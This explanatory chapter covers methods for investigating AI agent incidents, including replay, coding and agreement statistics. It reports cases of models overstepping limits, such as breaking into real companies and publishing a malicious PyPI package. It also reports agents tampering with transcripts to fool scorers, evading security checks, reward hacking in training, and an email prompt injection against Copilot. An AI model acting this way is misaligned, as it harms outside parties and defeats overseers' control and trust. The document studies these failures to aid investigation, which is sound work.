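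Apparently nobody saw the tip during the 72 days. The police website had marked it as spam, and Anthropic's copy was sitting in its logs. Anthropic began a review on 23 July, only five days after the model sent the tip, but that review was meant to find internet access in tests that should have been sealed off. This test used the live web on purpose, so it is more useful to question the decisions of the people who designed it than the review's failure to find the tip. They let a model act on random real websites, apparently without arranging for anyone to read the results promptly. Even without knowing what happened in Philadelphia, they could have foreseen that the model might send false information to a real organisation.

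During the nine days, by contrast, at least one person at Anthropic knew. In July, three days after identifying the break-ins, the company had notified the organisations it could reach, though those cases were more urgent because Claude had taken working credentials. The delay may have a good explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of incident, some involving federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. To judge the delay fairly, an investigator would need to know who learned of the tip on 28 September, who had the authority to call the police, and when the first person told the second.

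## How can an investigator test which step caused the failure?

A timeline shows the order of events, but not whether one caused another. Assuming that an earlier event caused a later one just because it came first is the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). The wholesaler's backup started failing nine days before the deletion, but that didn't make the agent delete anything. The guess at step 3 is a more plausible cause because it concerned the same accounts and sounds like a reason to delete them. But the agent might have deleted the "T-" accounts even if it hadn't written that guess, and an investigator can't determine this by rereading the transcript.

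An investigator can sometimes rerun an agent from an earlier point in the timeline to see what it would have done under different conditions. The same test isn't possible with the employee, so nobody can find out what they would have done at 14:10 with a better approval screen.

### First errors and decisive errors

Some mistakes in a run are harmless. If the agent had made a typo in its first database query and then corrected it, the typo would be the *first error*, but the customers would have lost their accounts even without it. The *decisive error* is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. At the wholesaler, this was probably the guess at step 3. The *last chance to recover* is the latest point at which a correction could still have saved the run. This was the delete command at step 6, because nobody could undo the deletion without a working backup.

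*ReCast* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in systems of several agents, turns the middle term into a formula. Take a failed run, keep everything before step *t*, replace the action at *t* with a feasible correct one, and let the system continue from there. If the new run succeeds, *t* is a decisive error, and the earliest one is the root cause:

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns failure into success }

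*Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and holds the agent that acted at t* responsible. *ReCast* considers only models' actions, so the employee's approval could not be the decisive error, no matter how misleading the screen was.

The formula also requires judgement, because it can identify a reasonable step as the root cause. At step 2, the agent listed the kinds of account number, which was reasonable. But it could have searched for the column that marked the real test records, and that would also have saved the run, so the formula alone would make step 2 the root cause. Researchers therefore add conditions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs the diagnosing model to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and still went wrong. It also rules out later steps that only repeat or spread an earlier mistake.

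In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count. The method attributes the failure to step 16, because the table was usable and step 19 only passed on the error.

Papers define a decisive error differently. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) also uses the term "decisive error step", but means the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, whether or not correcting it would have prevented the failure. Even with an agreed definition, experts may disagree about a particular run, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels of the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous. An investigator who names a decisive error should therefore state what correction they have in mind.

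### Running the agent again

The *counterfactual test* asks what would have happened if one step had been different. Replay carries it out in four stages:

1. Restore the agent's context, its files and the systems around it to their state just before the step.
2. Repeat the original step, let the agent continue on its own, and do this many times.
3. Restore the same state, replace the step, change nothing else, and let the agent continue as many times again.
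4. Compare how often the two sets of runs fail.

The second stage is easy to leave out, because the investigator already knows that the original run failed. But the same agent may succeed on another attempt, and without this control the investigator would credit the replacement with successes that would have happened anyway. The effect of the step is a difference between two rates:

effect = failure rate with the original step − failure rate with the replacement

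Suppose the wholesaler's investigator restores a copy of the database and runs the agent 20 times with the original guess. It deletes live accounts in 16 of those runs. In another 20 runs, the agent opens five of the "T-" accounts instead of guessing, and it deletes live accounts in 5:

16/20 − 5/20 = 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55

Twenty runs is a small sample, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The standard error of the difference is:

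√(0.80 × 0.20 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.132

The 95% interval is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.132, or about 0.29 to 0.81. The guess almost certainly mattered, but the interval is too wide to show whether its effect was moderate or very large. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many runs.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for any differences between the replay and the original afternoon, such as those that arise because somebody has to stand in for the employee and decide what to approve. The stand-in should at least follow the same rule in both sets of runs.

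A third set of runs would measure how often the agent makes the guess at all. For these runs, the investigator restores the state before step 3 and lets the agent write freely. A guess that occurs in one run out of ten can still have an effect of 0.55 when it occurs. The company needs the frequency to help estimate how often to expect the problem, and the effect to determine whether correcting the guess would help.

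### ReplayRCA: scoring a diagnosis by replay

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to measure how well AI models diagnose other agents' failures. The agents worked in an online retailer's simulated back office, where they had to pay compensation for late deliveries, apply product recalls to the affected orders, and record warehouse damage. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy, a memo that changed the promised delivery dates but had a dull title, and, at the hardest level, a QR code that contradicted the printed label. Ordinary code checked whether the final refunds, cancellations, stock levels and emails were right.

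The benchmark includes only consistent failures. An agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts, and then succeed at most once in five restarts from just before its first irreversible action. These criteria left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each.

Each of 13 models read every failed run, told that it had failed but not why, and named one step and one replacement action. A program restored the exact state before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue alone five times. As a placebo, it did the same five times with the agent's own action. The score, *causal repair*, is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the placebo, which equals the effect defined above. The program discarded or shortened any free text in the replacement so that a model couldn't give the agent the answer in a note.

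| Model | Causal repair, in percentage points | 95% interval | Runs repaired in all five continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.3 | 40 to 63 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.4 | 38 to 59 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4 | 37 to 60 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 35 to 59 | 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 35 to 55 | 18 |
| GLM 5.3 | 45.2 | 36 to 55 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.9 | 33 to 53 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.9 | 32 to 54 | 21 |
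| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.3 | 31 to 53 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.4 | 28 to 48 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 26 to 47 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 26 to 47 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 22 to 43 | 14 |
| No diagnosis (agent's own action at a random step) | −0.6 | −2 to 0 | 3 |

The ranking means little because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points when it could reason for longer. The placebo in the last row is more informative, because the agents succeeded in 27.7% of those runs although nothing had changed. Without it, a repair that had no effect would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

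One run shows how much a small difference in diagnosis can matter. An agent handled a customer's compensation in 44 steps, but its email to the customer left out something the task required. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Three Claude models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in one to three of five continuations, compared with none with the original step. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, which reduced the agent's successes from three in five to none. Five continuations are very few for judging a single diagnosis, and the average over 62 runs is much more reliable.

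Canale and Soulis state that a successful repair does not necessarily identify the root cause. If an agent skips the policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund may prevent the failure. An investigator looking for the decisive error has to find the earliest correction that works. Testing every step of a 66-step run with 40 continuations each would take 2,640 runs, so the timeline is most useful here for narrowing the test to a few candidate steps.

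Always choosing the last step works poorly, although it agrees with the human labels in 67 to 96% of cases on some older benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 28.1 points when it had to choose the last step and 45.2 when it could choose any step. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model, and some failures combined several independent mistakes that a single action can't correct.

In a second test, models watched the runs step by step without knowing how they would end, and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the 62 failing runs fell from 45.2 points in the first test to 30.6. Three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference. At least one model therefore found mistakes more easily after being told that there was one, so a supervisor may not have been able to spot the same mistake at the time.

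The results come from one simulation, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. A stronger agent had only three consistent failures in 210 attempts, and none of the three passed the second check. Real incidents may well come from rare runs of strong agents, which this selection leaves out.

### Anthropic's edited transcripts

Anthropic first explained its models' break-ins by saying that the models mistook real systems for part of a simulation, but it later withdrew this explanation. If this was the cause, changing the belief should change the behaviour. For its September assessment, the company restarted models from points in three of the four incidents, edited the text they saw, and had another model judge what they did next. Nobody can restore the real internet to an earlier state, so a Claude model made up the tool results in the longer continuations.

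The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, where fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it committed to this plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

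If an honest mistake about the setting had been the main cause, serious doubt should have made the model more cautious. These results are strong evidence against that explanation, though the belief did matter somewhat, since the model stopped pursuing its original plan when it was certain that the systems were real. The model was also able to recognise the evidence. When separate copies of it were shown each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgement for about 1% of them.

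Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was very similar to its fictional target's. The edits here separate two possible causes: whether the model thought the company was real and whether it thought it had permission.

| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
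| A banner on the company's system prohibiting access | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

The formula above gives an effect of 2 percentage points for proof that the company was real and 46 for the banner. Most of the actions that remained after the banner only read data. The assumption that the exercise authorised the attack therefore looks like a cause, but doubt about whether the company existed does not.

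The third case shows why the order of events is not enough to establish cause. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system, later recognised a real company's name, and stopped. When Anthropic resumed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the company had a fictional name. Recognition probably contributed, but the original stop was mostly luck, so the timeline alone makes recognition look like a more reliable cause than it was.

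Inserting a statement into the model's reasoning that the company was real made the model back off every time. A neutral insertion also raised the rate of backing off, from 5.5% to 14%, so the fair comparison is between 100% and 14%. As with the placebo in the benchmark, intervening can change the result by itself.

Another edit told this model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then quit in every run within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down. The lack of a way to quit therefore looks like a contributing factor. It may also have contributed to the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up but the command didn't work. Anthropic has not replayed that run.

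Anthropic also paused the transcripts and inserted questions, as if a person had interrupted. Shortly after committing to the PyPI plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero. After the second compaction of its context, the figure jumped to about 40%, which is another reason to record every compaction in the timeline. The answers are evidence against the idea that the model never considered the risk, but they can't establish what it believed, because they depended on how the question was framed. The model acknowledged harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when told that its answer was a private note.

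An edit in the middle of a run leaves the earlier misbehaviour in place, and the model may continue it. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic therefore also ran a similar scenario from the beginning, with a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and the five other models in 12% to 39%.

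The scenario alone doesn't explain the behaviour, since most models usually didn't cause severe harm in it. The exact rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they regarded the situation as fake in some way, and this time they were right. The company's claim that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication is too strong, because in a separate test of attempts to escape a sandbox, its own figures were 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for Mythos 5.

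### What a replay can't settle

The July attack on Hugging Face would be very hard to replay. To restore one agent to a particular minute, an investigator would also have to restore the message board and outside servers as they stood then, along with the hundreds of other agents that were changing them. A replay would also need the main model, but according to METR, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query it.

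That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented anyone from replaying the agents responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI kept the model's files in restricted storage, so a supervised replay may still be possible. Replaying the attack with another model would test that model instead. When Anthropic tried newer models on its old transcripts, Opus 5 almost never backed off at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours, although it behaved much better in the other two cases.

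Replay can also miss a real cause when several causes were each sufficient. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the machine hosting their sandbox. If an investigator removed either agent's success, the other agent would still have had access, and the test might show no effect on the attack. *FALAT* (2026) looks for the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would have made the run succeed. Testing every combination of two suspected causes takes four sets of runs: with both, with neither, and with each alone. Five causes take 32 sets, or 640 runs at 20 per set.

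If several causes were all necessary, the effects of removing each one can add up to more than 100%, so they can't be treated as shares of the blame. The wholesaler's deletion needed both the guess and the approval, and removing either might have prevented nearly all the failures.

### Training as a cause

Replay starts with a model that is already trained, so it can't show why the model tended to cheat or ignore warnings. To test that, an investigator would have to train a second model with one thing changed, which takes far more compute than a few hundred replays.

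Anthropic has come closest to such a test. Some of its training tasks are deliberately impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without them, partly because it suspected the tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them more usable, so the company released that one. After the incidents, it resumed training from a midway copy of the model with a broader set of impossible tasks. It then scored the new version and the released one for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The new version averaged about 2.8 and the released one about 4.1.

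Anthropic now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The broader set contained more than the tasks originally left out, and the two original versions also differed in another reward, which penalised unnecessary questions. The score measures a tendency in simulations, so it can't show whether the alternative model would have published the package. The company found no single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

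Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 in it. One was the ordinary model, and the other had been deliberately trained in *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in training by a route the developers didn't intend. The ordinary model never attacked, while the other did so in 38% of runs. This shows that training a model to hack rewards can produce the behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI.

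OpenAI's evidence comes from the records of its own training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it gained access to where the original was stored and copied the answer. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, though the site didn't allow this, so it took full control of its machine and changed the time. Both agents received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and infrastructure probing increased during training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

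Behaviour that earns rewards and then becomes more common is consistent with training having caused it, but OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those rewards, and a more capable model might find more ways to cheat even without them. Training alone was probably not enough to cause the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the hacking test with the system prompt and scaffold from its public products, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI changed the prompt and scaffold together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the drop. METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

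## What does thematic analysis find, and how is it done?

Thematic analysis sorts the evidence by pattern instead of by time, to show which problems recur across runs. An investigator with hundreds of runs may want to know this first. Timelines aren't designed to show it, and neither are replays, which test one suspected cause at a time, usually in a single run.

### Coding a set of runs

Suppose the wholesaler suspects that the deletion was not a one-off, and collects the last 200 runs in which its agent asked an employee for permission. The analysts first have to choose the unit of evidence. One approval request, together with everything the agent read and wrote since the previous request, would be a better unit than a whole run or a single sentence. A run can contain both a sensible request and a misleading one, and nobody can tell whether "the test records" is misleading without knowing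 what the agent had found beforehand.

The analysts then read some of these passages and attach a short label, called a *code*, to whatever seems relevant. They compare each new passage with earlier ones under the same code, and they split, merge or redefine codes that no longer fit. The result is a *codebook*, which defines each code well enough for somebody else to apply it. The wholesaler's might include these entries:

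| Code | Apply it when | Don't apply it when |
|---|---|---|
| Guess restated as fact | The agent drops a "probably" that it wrote earlier | The agent checked the guess in between |
| Scope missing | The request omits how many records the action affects | The approval screen displays the number anyway |
| Quick approval | The employee approves within ten seconds | The employee had already reviewed the same action |

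The deletion gets the first two codes but not the third, because the employee took six minutes to answer.

Next, two people code the same passages without seeing each other's labels. Their disagreements often come from vague definitions in the codebook, so they revise it before coding the rest.

Analysts next combine related codes into themes. The first two codes, for example, might together suggest that employees approve bad requests because the agent leaves out what they need to know. A theme is a claim about the evidence, so the analysts should look for passages that contradict it. If employees approved wrong deletions just as readily when the agent gave the full number, the theme is wrong or at least incomplete. Analysts who skip this step can easily fill a report with quotations that all support the same idea.

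Searching an agent's logs for error messages can miss failures that reading them might reveal. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that 75.17% of the failures it recorded were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without raising an error.

Analysts usually stop looking for new codes at *saturation*, the point where further passages produce no new ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how soon this happens, using 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 17 of its broader categories and, on average, 80.8% of its 26 most specific labels. It took 500 runs to reach 95.4% of the specific labels and 2,000 to reach 99.2%. The rarest labels included agents refusing to revise a position and agents misreading a tool's output. These figures are probably optimistic because the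 sampled runs were already labelled, and a team starting with 50 unlabelled runs might not have thought of the same categories.

### Agreement beyond chance

The percentage of passages on which two coders agree makes them look better than they are, because even people who label at random agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Suppose two of the wholesaler's analysts decide whether "guess restated as fact" applies to each of 100 passages:

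| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| **Coder A: no** | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| **Total** | 27 | 73 | 100 |

They agree on 85 passages. Coder A says yes 28% of the time and coder B 27%, so if their answers had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on about 60% of passages:

chance agreement = (0.28 × 0.27) + (0.72 × 0.73) ≈ 0.601

Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

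κ = (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.62

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Kappa is especially useful for rare codes, where raw agreement is most misleading. If two coders review 100 passages, both say yes to 2, both say no to 94, and each alone says yes to 2 of the remaining 4, they agree on 96% of passages, but kappa is only 0.48. The lower figure is fair because they agree on only two of the six passages that either of them flagged.

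Experts can disagree a lot even with written definitions. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of what multi-agent systems lose by having to coordinate, four expert annotators judged whether agents had "grounded" their exchanges, roughly whether they confirmed information before relying on it. The annotators' agreement was 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

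A high kappa doesn't show that the codes are right, because two coders who both know how an incident ended may see the same "warning signs" in hindsight. Some qualitative researchers, notably the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, reject agreement as a standard because they regard coding as interpretation and expect different readers to notice different things. That is reasonable for exploring what interviews mean, but an investigator who wants to publish a count, such as "agents hid the scope in 40% of requests", needs to show that somebody else would count roughly the same number.

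### HFACS and patient safety reviews

Codes drawn from the data can capture something nobody expected, but two teams will produce different lists, which makes their findings hard to compare. Investigators who want to compare many accidents therefore often set the codes in advance.

Many in aviation use the *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000. It sorts causes into four levels, which Ezell and colleagues list as unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The Tempe crash had contributing factors at every level. The operator's attention to her phone was an unsafe act, and the car's failure to alert her in time was a precondition. Uber's poor oversight of its operators was unsafe supervision, and its inadequate risk assessment was an organisational influence. An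 analyst who codes a hundred crashes this way can see whether weak supervision is a recurring problem, which a single investigation can't show.

The software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path is harder to classify. HFACS classifies human error, so analysts have to list this failure as a precondition, part of the operator's surroundings, although it was at least as important as anything she did.

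English hospitals use a looser method, the *thematic review*, under NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which aims for learning and improvement rather than blame. Before the framework, severity largely determined whether a hospital had to investigate an incident. In its *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022), NHS England asks hospitals to consider instead how much they could learn. If they already understand why a certain kind of fall keeps happening, their time is better spent preventing it than investigating the next one.

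A thematic review examines several incidents together. NHS England's guidance describes its purpose as finding patterns that help to answer a question, show links or identify problems, mostly from written reports and interviews. A hospital might review thirty falls and find that most happened during a change of shift, but it would not learn from this why a particular patient fell.

HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in England's health service, found that staff were interested in thematic analysis but had difficulty applying it, as they did with other tools for analysing whole systems. It also found that coroners' expectations can influence how a hospital responds to an incident. This isn't surprising, because a coroner has to explain one particular death, which a review of thirty cases doesn't do.

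### Three classes of cause for agent incidents

An agent can misread a situation, and it can also be part of the situation someone else faces, so investigators need categories that HFACS lacks. Ezell and colleagues propose three classes of cause and link each to the information an investigator needs to identify it. The last column of the table below applies these classes to the wholesaler.

| Class | What it covers | Information needed | At the wholesaler |
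|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | System prompt, scaffold logs, design documents, change logs | The approval screen displayed neither the command nor the number of accounts |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | User's prompts, outside information the agent received, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors | The login could delete live accounts, and no document explained "T-" |
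| Cognitive errors | Faults in observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Reasoning text, responses and actions | The agent took "T-" to mean "test" on too little evidence |

Reasoning text, actions and timestamps help identify all three classes. The exact model version and settings also help, mainly because they let an investigator reconstruct the incident.

"Cognitive" here describes observable faults in what an agent writes and does, and doesn't imply that it has a humanlike mind. The four kinds of fault are in observation, understanding, decision and action, which is the order in which an agent works. The wholesaler's agent never looked at the column that marked the real test records, which was a fault of observation. Its guess about the prefix was a fault of understanding, and requesting permission without giving the number was a fault of decision. There was no fault of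 action, since the delete command did what the agent intended.

Analysts can partly explain EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the internal records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose confidential data without any action by the user. The public facts support a label in each class. The scaffold failed to filter the instructions, and Copilot had access to an inbox that outsiders could write to. The cognitive error is less clear, because Copilot may have treated the instructions as the user's own, or may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These explanations require different fixes, and an analyst would need the logs and reasoning text to tell which is right.

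The categories overlap. For example, a reward function, the rule that scores an agent during training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. This is practical for a single incident, but it makes comparing many incidents harder because two analysts with different remedies in mind could code the same fact differently. The framework includes no test of whether analysts would do so.

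Coarse categories cause the opposite problem. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025) of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A broad scheme might record both as collisions with similar injuries and technical causes, and omit the difference an engineer would need to know about.

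### MAST: categories drawn from failed runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts read 150 *traces*, the records of runs in which several agents worked together, and coded the failures they found without using a predefined list. They compared new failures with earlier ones until further traces revealed no new types. Annotators then coded traces independently in three rounds, revising the definitions between rounds, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. The resulting *Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy* (MAST) has 14 types of failure in three groups.

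| Group | Share of failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
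| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of runs. One run can contain several failures, and the table doesn't show how many runs included a repeated step.

An earlier version of the paper covered just over 200 tasks. The October 2025 version applies the taxonomy to 1,642 traces, far too many for six people to label, so a language model did most of the labelling. On traces that people had also coded, the model was right 94% of the time, but its kappa was 0.77. Kappa is lower because most types of failure are absent from most traces, so "no" is usually the right answer.

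The human kappa of 0.88 for MAST is much higher than the 0.398 in *The Collaboration Tax*, but the two aren't directly comparable. The annotators judged different things, and those who built MAST had discussed their disagreements and improved the definitions before reaching that score. Annotators who use the codebook without those discussions will probably agree less.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST's fixed list of categories to three failures by groups of forecasting agents. Two fit well, one in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view and one in which later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the third, agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates, which matched no single type. The paper chooses type 2.4 as the closest and describes it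 as agents interpreting the same target differently, but MAST defines type 2.4 as withholding information. Two studies that share a list of codes are comparable only if they also use the same definitions.

Published frequencies also need care. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents failure rates for its own agents that match MAST's to the decimal. These figures almost certainly come from the MAST paper, so they should not be treated as independent confirmation.

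### METR's twelve sweeps

A *classifier sweep* uses a model to search every transcript and flag each passage that shows a named behaviour. METR ran twelve sweeps over the roughly 1,300 transcripts of the July incident. Together, these sweeps amount to a thematic analysis of a single case.

| Behaviour | What the sweep found |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face, or helping to | About 700 agents took part |
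| Communicating outside the main message board | Several other channels, in Artifactory and elsewhere |
| Deleting or editing messages | Some attempts, none successful; also one more hidden channel |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No other major target apart from OpenAI itself |
| Joining large shared projects | METR had no time to read most of the analysis |
| Working in organised teams | METR had no time to read most of the analysis |
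| Helping other agents without benefit to its own task | Many cases, including agents that risked failing their tasks |
| Deceiving humans | A few cases, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code |
| Evading security checks | Frequent in a smaller, earlier sweep; METR read little of the final analysis |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts; a follow-up found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts |
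| Manipulating its own chain of thought | No evidence |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it, and none did it |

The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each transcript in segments short enough to process at once. It wrote an explanation for every relevant entry, added a subcategory where one applied, and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. A second AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and summarised what it found.

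METR's procedure resembles the wholesaler's in some ways. METR chose the behaviours beforehand, the subcategories gave the model some room to record unexpected ones, and random selection made it less likely that the summary would contain only striking cases. METR also revised its codes as it went. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified tool results, so METR added a sweep for tampering after finding them in follow-up work. When METR sorted the board's messages into 56 kinds of work, the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer directly, so METR merged the two. But METR reports no independent second coding of the sweeps and no kappa, and the tampering sweep still missed the falsification by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board.

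Small changes to a definition had large effects on the estimates. The tampering sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. Both numbers can be correct, but either would mean little if reported without its definition.

The sweep for alerting humans produced only ten hits, and some were false alarms, so the final count is a range. In the genuine cases, some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, or saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Others took their concerns to the message board, treating it as the proper authority. One posted a request there for urgent containment after finding a private key in some logs.

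Reading a small sample would probably have missed this theme. On its first visit, METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for several behaviours. If six of 1,300 agents considered alerting someone, a random sample of 30 has an 87% chance of containing none of them. If only three did, the chance is 93%. It is even harder to establish from a sample that no agent alerted anyone, because one exception would disprove it.

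Comparing themes also showed that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but seldom about hiding from people, a pattern not visible in the main events. For example, one agent disguised a stolen credential so that a scanner would not reject its files. In the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to falsify their transcripts always aimed to fool the automated scorer. This suggests that agents were trying to pass whatever check stood in their way rather than being generally secretive, although METR can't rule out that its sweeps missed better-hidden attempts.

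### Why a frequent theme need not be a cause

A behaviour can be common in failed runs because it is common in all runs. If agents repeat steps in 60% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones, repetition would top a list of the most frequent failures but barely distinguish the two groups. A mistake that occurs in 10% of failed runs and 1% of successful ones is rarer but much more likely to help explain the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* therefore compares failed and successful runs to find which types of failure differ between them. Even a clear difference doesn't prove that a behaviour causes failure, because a hard task could produce both.

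The way investigators select their evidence can also create a theme. Almost every transcript in METR's final set mentions the main message board, largely because OpenAI selected transcripts that did. Investigators therefore can't tell from this proportion how common the board was among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, or whether agents without it would have behaved better.

How often a motive appears doesn't show how much it mattered. METR's model assigned 367 motive labels to 100 attacking agents, and could give each agent several. An interest in solutions or records of other runs appeared about three times as often among these labels as among the agents' main motives. The model also labelled 44 agents as exploring opportunistically, which describes how they behaved at least as much as why.

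Conversely, one rare event can change the course of later events, and a count of behaviours doesn't show that influence. In a count across 1,300 transcripts, the discovery that drew most of the board into the attack is a single entry.

METR partly allowed for this by weighting messages by their influence. Each time an agent read a message, a model scored from 1 to 5 how much the agent then changed what it was doing. METR squared the scores, so one reading scored 5 counted as much as 25 readings scored 1. On the afternoon of 11 July, the attack accounted for about 60% of the board's messages and files, but around 90% of those the model rated as highly important. A message can still influence other agents without causing the harm. The most important post by this measure contained code for placing altered programs in Artifactory's store, as part of a plan to replace the agents' targets with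 easier ones, but METR never saw that plan succeed.

To find out whether a theme is a cause, investigators have to change it and see what happens. Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company. Clearer role instructions, which address the system design group, raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by about 9 percentage points. Adding a check of the finished program against the overall goal raised it by about 16, although verification failures were the least common of the three groups. A team that started with the most frequent theme would have chosen the less effective fix, though these results come from one system and may not hold for others.

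## Can AI systems be trusted to read the records?

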